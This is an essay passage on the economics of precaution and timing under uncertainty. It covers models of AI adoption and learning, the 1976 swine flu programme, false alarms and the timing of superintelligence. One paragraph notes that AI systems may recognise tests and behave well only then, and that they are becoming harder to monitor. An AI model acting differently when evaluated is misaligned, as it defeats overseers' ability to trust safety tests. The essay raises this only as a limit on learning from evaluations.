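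Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better information justifies more prevention now only if prudence is at least twice absolute risk aversion, or P ≥ 2A. The condition is easiest to understand for utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, which economists use very often. For these, *v′* = *c*^(−γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Differentiating gives A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c. Prudence is then more than twice risk aversion when γ + 1 > 2γ, which means γ must be below 1.

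| γ | Value of an extra pound after wealth doubles | Prudence ÷ risk aversion | Effect of expected learning on prevention now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of what it was | 3 | More |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | None |
| 2 | 25% | 1.5 | Less |

Nobody knows the right value of γ. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100, and say a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Economists usually assume a value of 1 or more, in which case the prospect of learning is no reason for extra prevention and may be a reason for less. Many climate models use logarithmic utility, where γ is 1, and Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why people using these models found that learning hardly mattered.

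Irreversibility changes how learning affects consumption. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, people who expected no information consumed 10 in the first period, while those who expected the most informative research consumed 4. When this second group also could not remove the substance faster than it decays, they consumed less than 2. With γ at 1, learning had no effect until irreversibility was added, and then good enough research reduced consumption. With γ at 2, learning and irreversibility had opposing effects, and slightly better research could lower or raise consumption, depending on how good the research already was.

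This result and the 1974 one apply to different situations, so they are consistent. In the dam example, the first choice affects the future only by removing an option. In Gollier and colleagues' model, it also leaves people with more or less of a toxic stock, whatever they decide later. Gollier and colleagues proved that the risk of losing an option always favours precaution, while the effect on the stock can favour either more precaution or less.

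The condition concerns only the difference that expected learning makes, but it is easy to misread as a test of whether a precaution is worthwhile. A society with γ at 2 might still want severe limits on a dangerous chemical, though slightly looser ones if it expects good research soon. The result also needs either a fairly special kind of utility function or a simple risk, such as one that is small or has only two possible outcomes. Gollier and colleagues showed that with other preferences, one can always construct a case where learning favours precaution and another where it doesn't. I think this is a good reason to distrust any general claim that scientific uncertainty by itself favours either acting early or waiting.

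### Learning by waiting

All of these models assume passive learning, meaning that people learn more about the risk through time or research whether or not the suspected activity goes ahead. This was true of the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose orbit did not depend on human activity, but it is less obviously true of a new technology.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman applied passive learning to AI. In their model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the industries that switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, and this learning happens at the same rate however many industries have switched.

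Acemoglu and Lensman concluded that society should adopt such a technology gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous at the start. A disaster would take 20 years to appear on average and cause damage of one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

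In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when growth is very fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result holds only when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than what an industry produces with the technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

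These figures are illustrative, and part of the delay comes from Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the new technology is at first no more productive than the old one. Early adopters therefore take a risk for almost no gain. With these numbers, the formula implies that no industry should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first nine in the faster one. The wait would be shorter for a technology that was already much better at the start.

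Companies would not wait this long voluntarily, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even though the damage to democracy could be among the worst. So even if passive learning makes delay worthwhile, somebody has to enforce the delay.

### Learning by doing

If people can discover a harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing about it by waiting. In a 1987 passage that Ha-Duong quotes, Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann wrote that it "surely" takes no algebra to see that this strengthens the case for some development.

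In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) concluded that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption. His January 2024 draft sets out a model with two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance that it is harmful is *μ*. A planner chooses how widely to use AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of that period equals the level of use, from zero with no use to certainty with full use. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of one unit of benefit in the second period.

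Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9. If nobody can learn anything, AI is worth using when *b* > *μd*, which means the chance of harm, *μ*, is below 25%.

Now suppose that people can learn by using AI and can stop using it at no cost. Full use in the first period brings *b* − *μd* on average. In the second period, the planner stops if AI has proved harmful and otherwise collects *b*, which has a probability of 1 − *μ*. Trying it is worthwhile if

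b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b ≥ 0,

and solving for *μ* gives

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/4.9,

or about 39%. The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 61%, but the plus sign follows from the inequality in its own proof.

With a 30% chance of harm, for example, using AI in both periods without learning has an expected value of −0.38. With learning, the value is +0.43. The entire gain of 0.81 comes from being able to stop, which has a 30% chance of being needed and would avoid a net loss of 3, discounted by a factor of 0.9 (0.3 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.81).

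If people can't reverse their use of AI, they learn about the harm but have to go on suffering it. Using AI fully at once is then best only if the chance of harm is below *b*/((1 + *δ*)*d* − *δb*), which is about 15%. Above that, the planner should start on a smaller scale, because limited use gives some chance of discovering the harm and leaves less to regret. The best scale is about two thirds of full use when the chance of harm is 20%, and half when it is 25%. Above about 29%, the planner should not start at all. (The draft gives a formula that would put this last limit at 33%, but the limit of 29% follows from its own description of the payoffs.)

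The draft also covers passive learning, which Gans calls "lab learning". The table shows when to use AI in the first period in each case. The entries for passive learning assume that laboratories are certain to discover any harm by the end of that period.

| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | Use it below 25% | Use it below 25% |
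| Passive learning | Use it below 25% | Use it below 15% |
| Learning by doing | Use it below 39% | Use it fully below 15%, partly up to 29% |

With a 20% chance of harm and no way to go back, it is best to wait if learning is passive, but to start at two thirds of full scale if people learn by doing. The two papers disagree mainly about whether people can find the harms of AI without using it widely, which is an empirical question.

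How much people can learn about a harm before a technology is widely used probably varies from harm to harm. Laboratories can test whether a model gives dangerous instructions or makes mistakes in diagnosis, but they are much worse at predicting how millions of people will change their behaviour. Gans gives the examples of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test, and AI in schools, which may discourage students at first but help them in the long run. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption that learning does not depend on use by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early use may speed up learning, but leave this to future work.

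Learning by doing can also be slow. In Gans's model, people learn whether there is harm at the end of the first period, in time to prevent the second period's damage if they can stop. Asbestos diseases took so long to appear that the British learned very little from its wide use until it had already harmed a great many of them. Someone also has to look for the harm, and after Lucy Deane's report, more than 30 years passed before anyone did a large study of asbestos workers.

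The best time to act also depends on how much people can learn from limited use. Gans assumes that a trial at a tenth of full scale has only a tenth of the chance of revealing a harm. If a small, well-observed trial instead teaches nearly as much as full use, people can learn about harms at a fraction of the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar approach, in which a regulator first decides whether an AI system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, and after a trial decides whether to release or withdraw it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also proposed small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so his practical advice is more cautious than "faster adoption" suggests.

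### Why these models do not cover extinction

Gans has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he considers similar to the harms of earlier information technology. The model suits these harms because people would survive the first period and could use what they learned. If the harm were human extinction, there would be no second decision, and the gain of 0.81 from being able to stop would disappear.

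Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period as before, but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in the first period. Using AI then gives a 99% chance of gaining 1.9 and a 1% chance of losing everything. This is better than never using it only if what would be lost is worth less than about 188 times one period's benefit (0.99 × 1.9 ÷ 0.01). Some people would accept that bet, particularly if they expected AI to cure most diseases. Others would think the figure absurdly low, and the possibility of learning does not support either view.

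The two models also assume that damage rises in proportion to use, so a world that has adopted AI in a tenth of its industries suffers a tenth of the damage. That is reasonable for lost jobs, but a single developer might be able to build a system capable of killing everyone, and slow adoption elsewhere would then give little protection.

Both models also measure damage in the same units as output, at a fixed rate. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that this may not hold for existential risk and refer to work by the economist Charles Jones. In Jones's model, the case for using a technology that might kill everyone depends heavily on people's relative risk aversion and on whether the value of consumption has an upper limit. If it does, extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing to people's lives, and no amount of wealth can justify more than a small chance of everyone dying.

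Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% chance of disaster by doubling a survey estimate of about 10% for existential risk, to allow for lesser misuses. But the disaster in their model costs an industry between one and five times its output, which people could survive, so the 40 to 60 years are not advice about extinction.

Learning by doing could still reduce the risk of extinction if dangerous systems first caused smaller accidents that people survived and understood. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether there would be such warning, and models that assume the harm is survivable can't resolve that disagreement.

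### When waiting does not teach

Every argument for waiting to learn assumes that the knowledge will come and be correct. Ha-Duong's model assumed that people would know by 2020 how serious climate damage would be. In the mid-1990s, the usual estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C. Twenty-five years of research by thousands of scientists had halved the range, which is an achievement but much less than the model assumed.

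New research can also take people further from the truth. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) call this "negative learning" in *Negative learning and global environmental change*, and argue that it may have affected policy on the ozone layer, the West Antarctic ice sheet, and forecasts of population and energy use. The ozone layer is a good example because the scientists were careful and honest. Between 1979 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% to less than 5%, as chemists revised their models. Someone who had waited for better evidence would have felt reassured by 1984, a year before the ozone hole was reported. The models had left out the reactions on cloud particles that caused the hole.

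The danger comes from trusting new evidence too much. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and people believe a test always passes safe technologies and passes harmful ones only one time in ten. If the technology passes, they will lower their estimate of the chance of harm to about 2%. But if the test cannot detect this kind of harm, every technology passes, and the chance is still 20%. If early action is worthwhile above 12.5%, as in the timing test's example, they would wait when they should act. Oppenheimer and colleagues simulated mistakes of this kind in climate policy and found that they could lead to bad decisions and large losses.

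AI systems create an unusual version of this problem because they may recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use, and repeating the same test for another year would make people more confident without making them better informed. Later systems may also be harder to study. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that, in tests before release, several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems had weakened.

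## What acting too early costs

A false alarm, meaning action against a risk that turns out not to be real or serious, has costs, so acting at once isn't necessarily the safe choice, even when waiting may teach people nothing. Many of these costs never appear in the precaution's budget, but in the timing test they all belong in *C*, the cost of acting, which the earlier examples treated as a single known number.

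The simplest harm of acting too early is effort spent on the wrong problem. Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, badly damaged the American maize crop in 1970, so the Department of Agriculture decided the country should plant more maize in 1971. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) counts this as one of four clear false alarms in health and environmental regulation.

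Rules can also outlive the reason for them. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission to irradiate canned bacon because animals that ate irradiated food produced fewer surviving young. The agency approved no new uses of irradiation on food until the 1980s, by which time the World Health Organization had found the treatment safe for consumers. The sweetener saccharin carried an American cancer warning from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress dropped the warning only in 2000, after researchers concluded that the mechanism behind the tumours does not operate in people. Officials have a reason to keep such rules, since they will get the blame if they lift one and harm follows. A ban can also prevent people from gaining the practical experience that would show it is unnecessary.

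While a restriction lasts, people lose the benefits of the restricted activity. Irradiation kills bacteria in meat, and the Department of Agriculture estimated that treating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner think the real loss was small, because better hygiene could have prevented much of the same illness.

Some precautions create new dangers. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, because the body can turn them into substances that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning, and nobody had found a single substitute that did everything they did. The government instead required less nitrite, combined with vitamin C or a similar compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts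 of the carcinogens.

Lost credibility is the hardest harm to measure, because its effects appear when the next warning comes. If people ignore that warning, late action becomes less likely to work against a danger that may be real. A restriction or a mass treatment can do all of this damage at once, on top of unrecoverable equipment costs.

### The swine flu vaccination programme of 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the standard account, reports that investigators eventually found 13 cases and that as many as 500 recruits had probably caught the virus. But investigators found no spread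 among people outside the camp, whether in the surrounding towns, at other army bases or abroad.

The virus worried experts because it resembled the one that had killed about 500,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. New strains had caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968. According to a popular theory, pandemics came about every 11 years, though the evidence for this was weak.

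On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met to decide what to do. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but none of them gave a figure aloud. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him. The CDC's staff had rejected a stockpile the day before, because a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity and flu could spread through a city in that time.

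The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that presented a single choice, "go or no go", with two weeks to decide. The deadline was real for the manufacturers, who grow flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the year's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain that the industry usually slaughtered its roosters at that point, and that once it had done so it could not have resumed production for several months.

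Officials described a greater danger as the news moved up the government. In his memo, Sencer called a pandemic a "strong possibility". When David Mathews, the secretary of health, asked what the probability was, an official told him it was unknown, and Mathews decided that an unknown probability was enough to require action. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans". Neustadt and Fineberg point out that the committee had estimated the odds of the virus spreading, and that few members had expected it to be severe. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population.

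Trials soon showed that a single dose did not work in children. The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to pay any claims for injury. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people, a fifth of the population, in ten weeks.

Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. Early figures suggested a rate of one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million among everyone else. The CDC later estimated about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would be roughly 450 extra cases in all. The government suspended the programme on 16 December.

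The pandemic never came. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. Including legal and administrative costs, the lawsuits probably cost about as much as the $100 million it had spent on the programme. Joseph Califano, the next secretary of health, dismissed Sencer and asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to find out what his department should learn from the episode.

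### Which part of the decision was wrong

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for combining two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers needed to know in March whether to make the vaccine, but the decision to inject it could wait. Neustadt and Fineberg would have had the government make the vaccine and prepare the clinics, but start injections only after a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

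Ordering the vaccine was reasonable on what people knew at the time. Sencer's memo put the cost of the whole programme at $134 million, including $100 million for the vaccine. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, and the 1957 pandemic $7 billion. A 2% chance of another like them implies an expected loss of $78 million to $140 million, and a 20% chance implies ten times as much. If the vaccine prevented most of the damage, it was therefore worth roughly its price at the lowest odds the committee members had in mind, and far more than that at the highest.

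The choice between vaccinating people in advance and stockpiling the vaccine is closer than the programme's reputation suggests. A stockpile would have saved little of the original budget, since the vaccine was three quarters of the cost. It would have prevented the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and most of the lawsuits, but it would also have slowed the response to a real pandemic. At that autumn's pace, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have taken 47 weeks. Alexander expected people to move much faster once they could see an outbreak, and sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and finished the job in two months.

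The two plans can be roughly compared by expected deaths. At one extra case per 100,000 people, vaccinating everyone would have caused about 2,100 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. If six in every 107 were fatal, about 120 people would have died. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, so a 2% chance of a repeat means 1,400 expected deaths. Vaccinating everyone in advance would then prevent more deaths than it caused if at least 9% of those 1,400 deaths would result from waiting for a second outbreak. With a 20% chance of a pandemic, 1% of the expected deaths would be enough.

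The CDC's staff therefore had a reasonable case for injecting early, given the odds in March. But the injections did not start until October. By then six more months had passed without another outbreak, and tests on monkeys and a few British volunteers had suggested that the virus was mild. If this evidence had reduced the chance of a pandemic to 0.2% (an invented figure), injecting early would have been the better choice only if waiting meant losing about 86% of the lives at stake. The mistake was to decide in March, when the question would be much easier to answer in the autumn, and then to go ahead without seriously reconsidering.

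The committee had also assumed that an unnecessary vaccination would do no harm. One member, Reuel Stallones, later described its reasoning as a four-cell table, with a pandemic or none on one side and a programme or none on the other. In his view, public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. Nobody could have predicted Guillain-Barré syndrome in particular, but Alexander had argued for caution about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies.

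Sencer and Donald Millar, who helped run the programme, still thought 30 years later that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. But even they accepted that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves "serious question and debate".

### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case against early action in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, discovering what goes wrong and correcting it. Requiring people to prove that something is harmless before they try it would prevent the discoveries that make people safer. The same activity is often both dangerous and protective. Running, for example, makes a heart attack more likely during the run and less likely the rest of the time.

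Wildavsky preferred resilience, the general ability to recover from whatever happens, to spending heavily on predicted dangers. Wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against many threats, including those nobody foresaw, while a specific precaution helps only if the prediction was right. In the summer of 1976, for example, while the government was preparing for flu, Legionnaires' disease, which nobody had known about, killed 29 people after an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Laboratory tests ruled out flu within two days of the first reports, and the CDC's scientists found the bacterium responsible the following January.

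Nick Bostrom objected in a 2002 paper on existential risks that trial and error does not work when nobody survives the error to learn from it. Wealth and spare capacity would not help then either. Trial and error can also fail when errors don't threaten extinction but are slow to appear, as with asbestos.

Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger with some confidence and know what to do about it. The hardest cases don't meet that condition, because the first error might be fatal but nobody knows how likely it is or what would prevent it. Study and some kinds of preparation suit these cases best, because they build the general knowledge and capacity he valued and don't stop anyone from experimenting.

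### How common false alarms are

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested a claim critics of precaution often make, that governments restrict harmless things all the time. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called an unnecessary regulation. Of the 88 they found, they accepted only four as unnecessary: the corn blight, saccharin, food irradiation and swine flu. These totals come from counting the entries in their full list.

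| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Autism and the MMR vaccine |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The count is accurate, but the share of false alarms depends heavily on the criteria. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk was not real. Four of the 88 cases met that standard, or about 5%. Among the 32 cases they settled as simply real or false, the share is one in eight. If every open case also turned out to be a false alarm, the share would be 36 of the 77 cases that regulators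 acted on, or 47%. That is very unlikely, but a case can easily stay open for decades under the standard of evidence they used.

Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out alarms that did harm without any regulation. Vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents believed the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. This exclusion makes sense in a study of regulators, but it makes their total a poor measure of how often warnings are wrong.

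The way the cases were selected is a bigger problem. The 88 cases came largely from a few books and articles by opponents of the regulations, including a later book by Wildavsky. Some of these critics included almost anything they disliked, and the list includes global warming, PCBs, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. The study is therefore good evidence that accusations of false alarm are often wrong. It cannot show how often precautions are unnecessary, which would require a representative sample of precautions. It also does not support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, since they did not collect both in the same way.

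### Crying wolf

Before the committee met in March 1976, the CDC's staff worried that people would accuse them of "crying wolf" if no pandemic came. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination. But the vaccination programme had many other problems, including the injuries and the dispute over who would pay for them, so we can't tell from it what effect a false alarm has by itself.

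Tornado warnings are a better test, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three quarters are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where a larger share of warnings had been false, tornadoes killed and injured more people. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share (a typical difference between places) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

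Simmons and Sutter studied casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, so other differences between places may explain part of the result. Later surveys asked people how they respond to warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though their beliefs about the local rate were only weakly related to the actual rate. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether they took protective action. Most respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. The effect is probably real in some places, but even the largest estimate is much smaller than the effect in the fable, where nobody responds to the last alarm.

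Robin Hanson has the same worry about AI. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that if many people raise the alarm before the problem is acute, the public will learn to dismiss such concerns as scaremongering and take them less seriously when they matter. He offered no data, and the tornado studies apply only loosely because people learn within an hour whether a tornado warning was right, while a warning about the coming decades may never clearly fail. AI has also improved so quickly since then that the public has had no long quiet period in which to lose interest. But years of useful and apparently harmless AI could persuade people that the early warnings were wrong.

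A warning is most likely to damage credibility when it gives a date or sounds more certain than the evidence allows. If the CDC had told the public in March 1976 that the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, people would have had reason to expect a quiet winter. Sencer and his superior were proud that they had refused to give a number.

### What delay would cost people alive today

Delaying advanced AI might do far more harm than losing saccharin or irradiated poultry. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the strongest recent version of this argument. It compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. About 62 million people die each year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

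His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. The result depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

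The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe at the start, and *r* the continuous rate at which research lowers it. The delay that gives people alive today the most years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these delays.

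| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years |

In Bostrom's models, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the optimal delay, as does valuing the first extra decades of life more than later ones, while expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. He also assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full use. He lists 14 ways a pause might backfire. For example, it could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, development could move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban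 could become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

The formula allows a launch at high risk. Under it, people should launch as soon as the risk of killing everyone has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). That threshold is 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 69% if it falls by only 1% a year. Many people would refuse such a bet even for a much longer life. When *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was discussed on LessWrong, one objection was that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves much of this out. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the push for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he belongs to a generation that Bostrom's argument is supposed to favour, but he fears that the race to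 superintelligence may kill him before he is 65.

The largest omission is future generations, whom Bostrom left out on purpose. In a note to the online version, he admits that he may never write the companion analysis. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he instead favored delay, arguing that if humanity could last for billions of years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

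Delay is risky even for people who give full weight to future generations, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this background danger with the danger from AI. Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In such a model, waiting is worthwhile until the risk from AI has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *h* is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and *r* is the proportional rate at which the risk from AI falls each year.

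Suppose *h* is 0.1% and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best wait for humanity's long-term survival is then about 38 years, when the AI risk is just under 1%. Bostrom's formula for people alive today gives nine years and accepts a risk of 19%. Most of the people who would gain from the shorter wait would be dead or very old by the end of the longer one, so the disagreement is partly moral and forecasts can't settle it. But both calculations assume that research keeps making AI safer during the delay. If it doesn't, waiting only means that more people alive today die of ordinary causes and that humanity is exposed to background risk for longer.

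## What haste does to the quality of science

Extra time helps only if researchers use it to find out something true, and people in a hurry tend to drop the steps that make research reliable. The best evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, because scientists published thousands of studies within months and other researchers could later compare them with ordinary work on other diseases.

### How urgency lowers reliability

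A doctor facing a new disease can give a drug to twenty patients this week, whereas a large trial may take months. If most of the twenty recover, nobody can tell whether the drug helped, because most might have recovered anyway. A fair test needs a control group of similar patients who do not get the drug. It also needs randomisation, meaning chance decides who goes into which group. Otherwise doctors may give the drug to patients who were already likely to do well.

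The test also needs enough patients. Suppose a disease kills 20% of hospitalised patients and a drug would reduce that to 15%. A trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*. But *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* found that the median early drug trial planned to enrol only 100 people in total. With 50 patients in each group, the chance of detecting the same effect is about 10%.

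Small trials also make positive results less trustworthy. Suppose one in ten of the drugs under test works this well, and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to save lives by chance. Then 78% of the positive results will be correct in the large trials, but only 31% in the trials of 100 patients.

Duplicated trials add to the problem. By June 2020, 132 registered randomised trials were testing hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*. If the drugs did nothing, about three of those trials would still show a benefit by chance. Rival trials also compete for the same patients, which leaves many of them smaller than planned.

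When research is rushed, reviewers have less time to catch its weaknesses, and politicians and newspapers may repeat a result before anyone has checked it. If doctors adopt a treatment because of a weak early study, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it, and this can delay the better study that would correct the first.

All of this lowers *e*, the chance that early action works. In the timing test's example, acting cost 10, the harm was 100, and late action worked three times in ten. Suppose that acting early means adopting one of these treatments, and that the harm is prevented if the treatment works. If the treatment comes from a large trial and has a 78% chance of working, early action is worthwhile when the probability of the risk is above 17%. If it comes from a small trial and has a 31% chance, the probability of the risk must be above 91%.

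### Hurried papers and ordinary ones

*Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo et al., 2021) examined 686 clinical papers on COVID-19 from the first months of the pandemic. More than half were case series, which describe a set of patients without a comparison group, and only six were randomised trials. The team matched 539 of the papers with papers of the same design that the same journals had published a year earlier. The journals accepted the COVID-19 papers in a median of 13 days, compared with 110 for the earlier papers. On standard quality checklists, the COVID-19 case series scored 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the earlier ones. The COVID-19 cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, scored 5.8 out of 8, compared with 7.1 for the earlier ones.

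Some of this gap probably arose because the disease was new. One checklist item is whether researchers followed patients for long enough, which was difficult when the disease was only months old. That item accounts for about two fifths of the gap for case series and a little over a quarter for cohort studies. Fast review can't explain all of the rest, because slower reviewers might have rejected more weak papers but could not have added a control group to a finished study.

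The leading journals had the same problem. *Following the science?* assessed papers that the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between February and May 2020. It rated 33% of the COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, compared with 73% of the papers on other subjects.

Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed trials of COVID-19 treatments around the world and found that only about 5% of trial arms (groups of patients assigned to the same treatment) were both randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer. PharmTech (2021) also reported this figure. In *Re-evaluating clinical trials to ensure their effective progress*, Woodcock (2021) added that many small trials were studying similar treatments in similar patients.

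Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) applied a less demanding test and got a better result. In *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, they studied 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. They called a trial informative if it did not repeat an earlier one, had a sound design and could recruit the patients it planned for. Of the 194 trials they could judge on all three criteria, 30% met them all. Only 4% of trials were exact repeats, but 82% tested the same treatment in the same kind of patient as another trial.

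These numbers look less alarming beside those for ordinary research. Only about a quarter of pre-pandemic trials on heart disease, diabetes and lung cancer passed a similar test in *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice* (Hutchinson, Moyer and colleagues, 2022). *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (Smith, DeVito and colleagues, 2023) compared about 800 registered COVID-19 drug trials with equally large samples of earlier ones.

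| | COVID-19 | Similar illnesses, such as pneumonia | Any other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a control group | 87% | 88% | 75% |
| Randomised | 82% | 83% | 70% |
| Blinded (some of those involved did not know who got what) | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Median number of patients | 100 | 120 | 80 |

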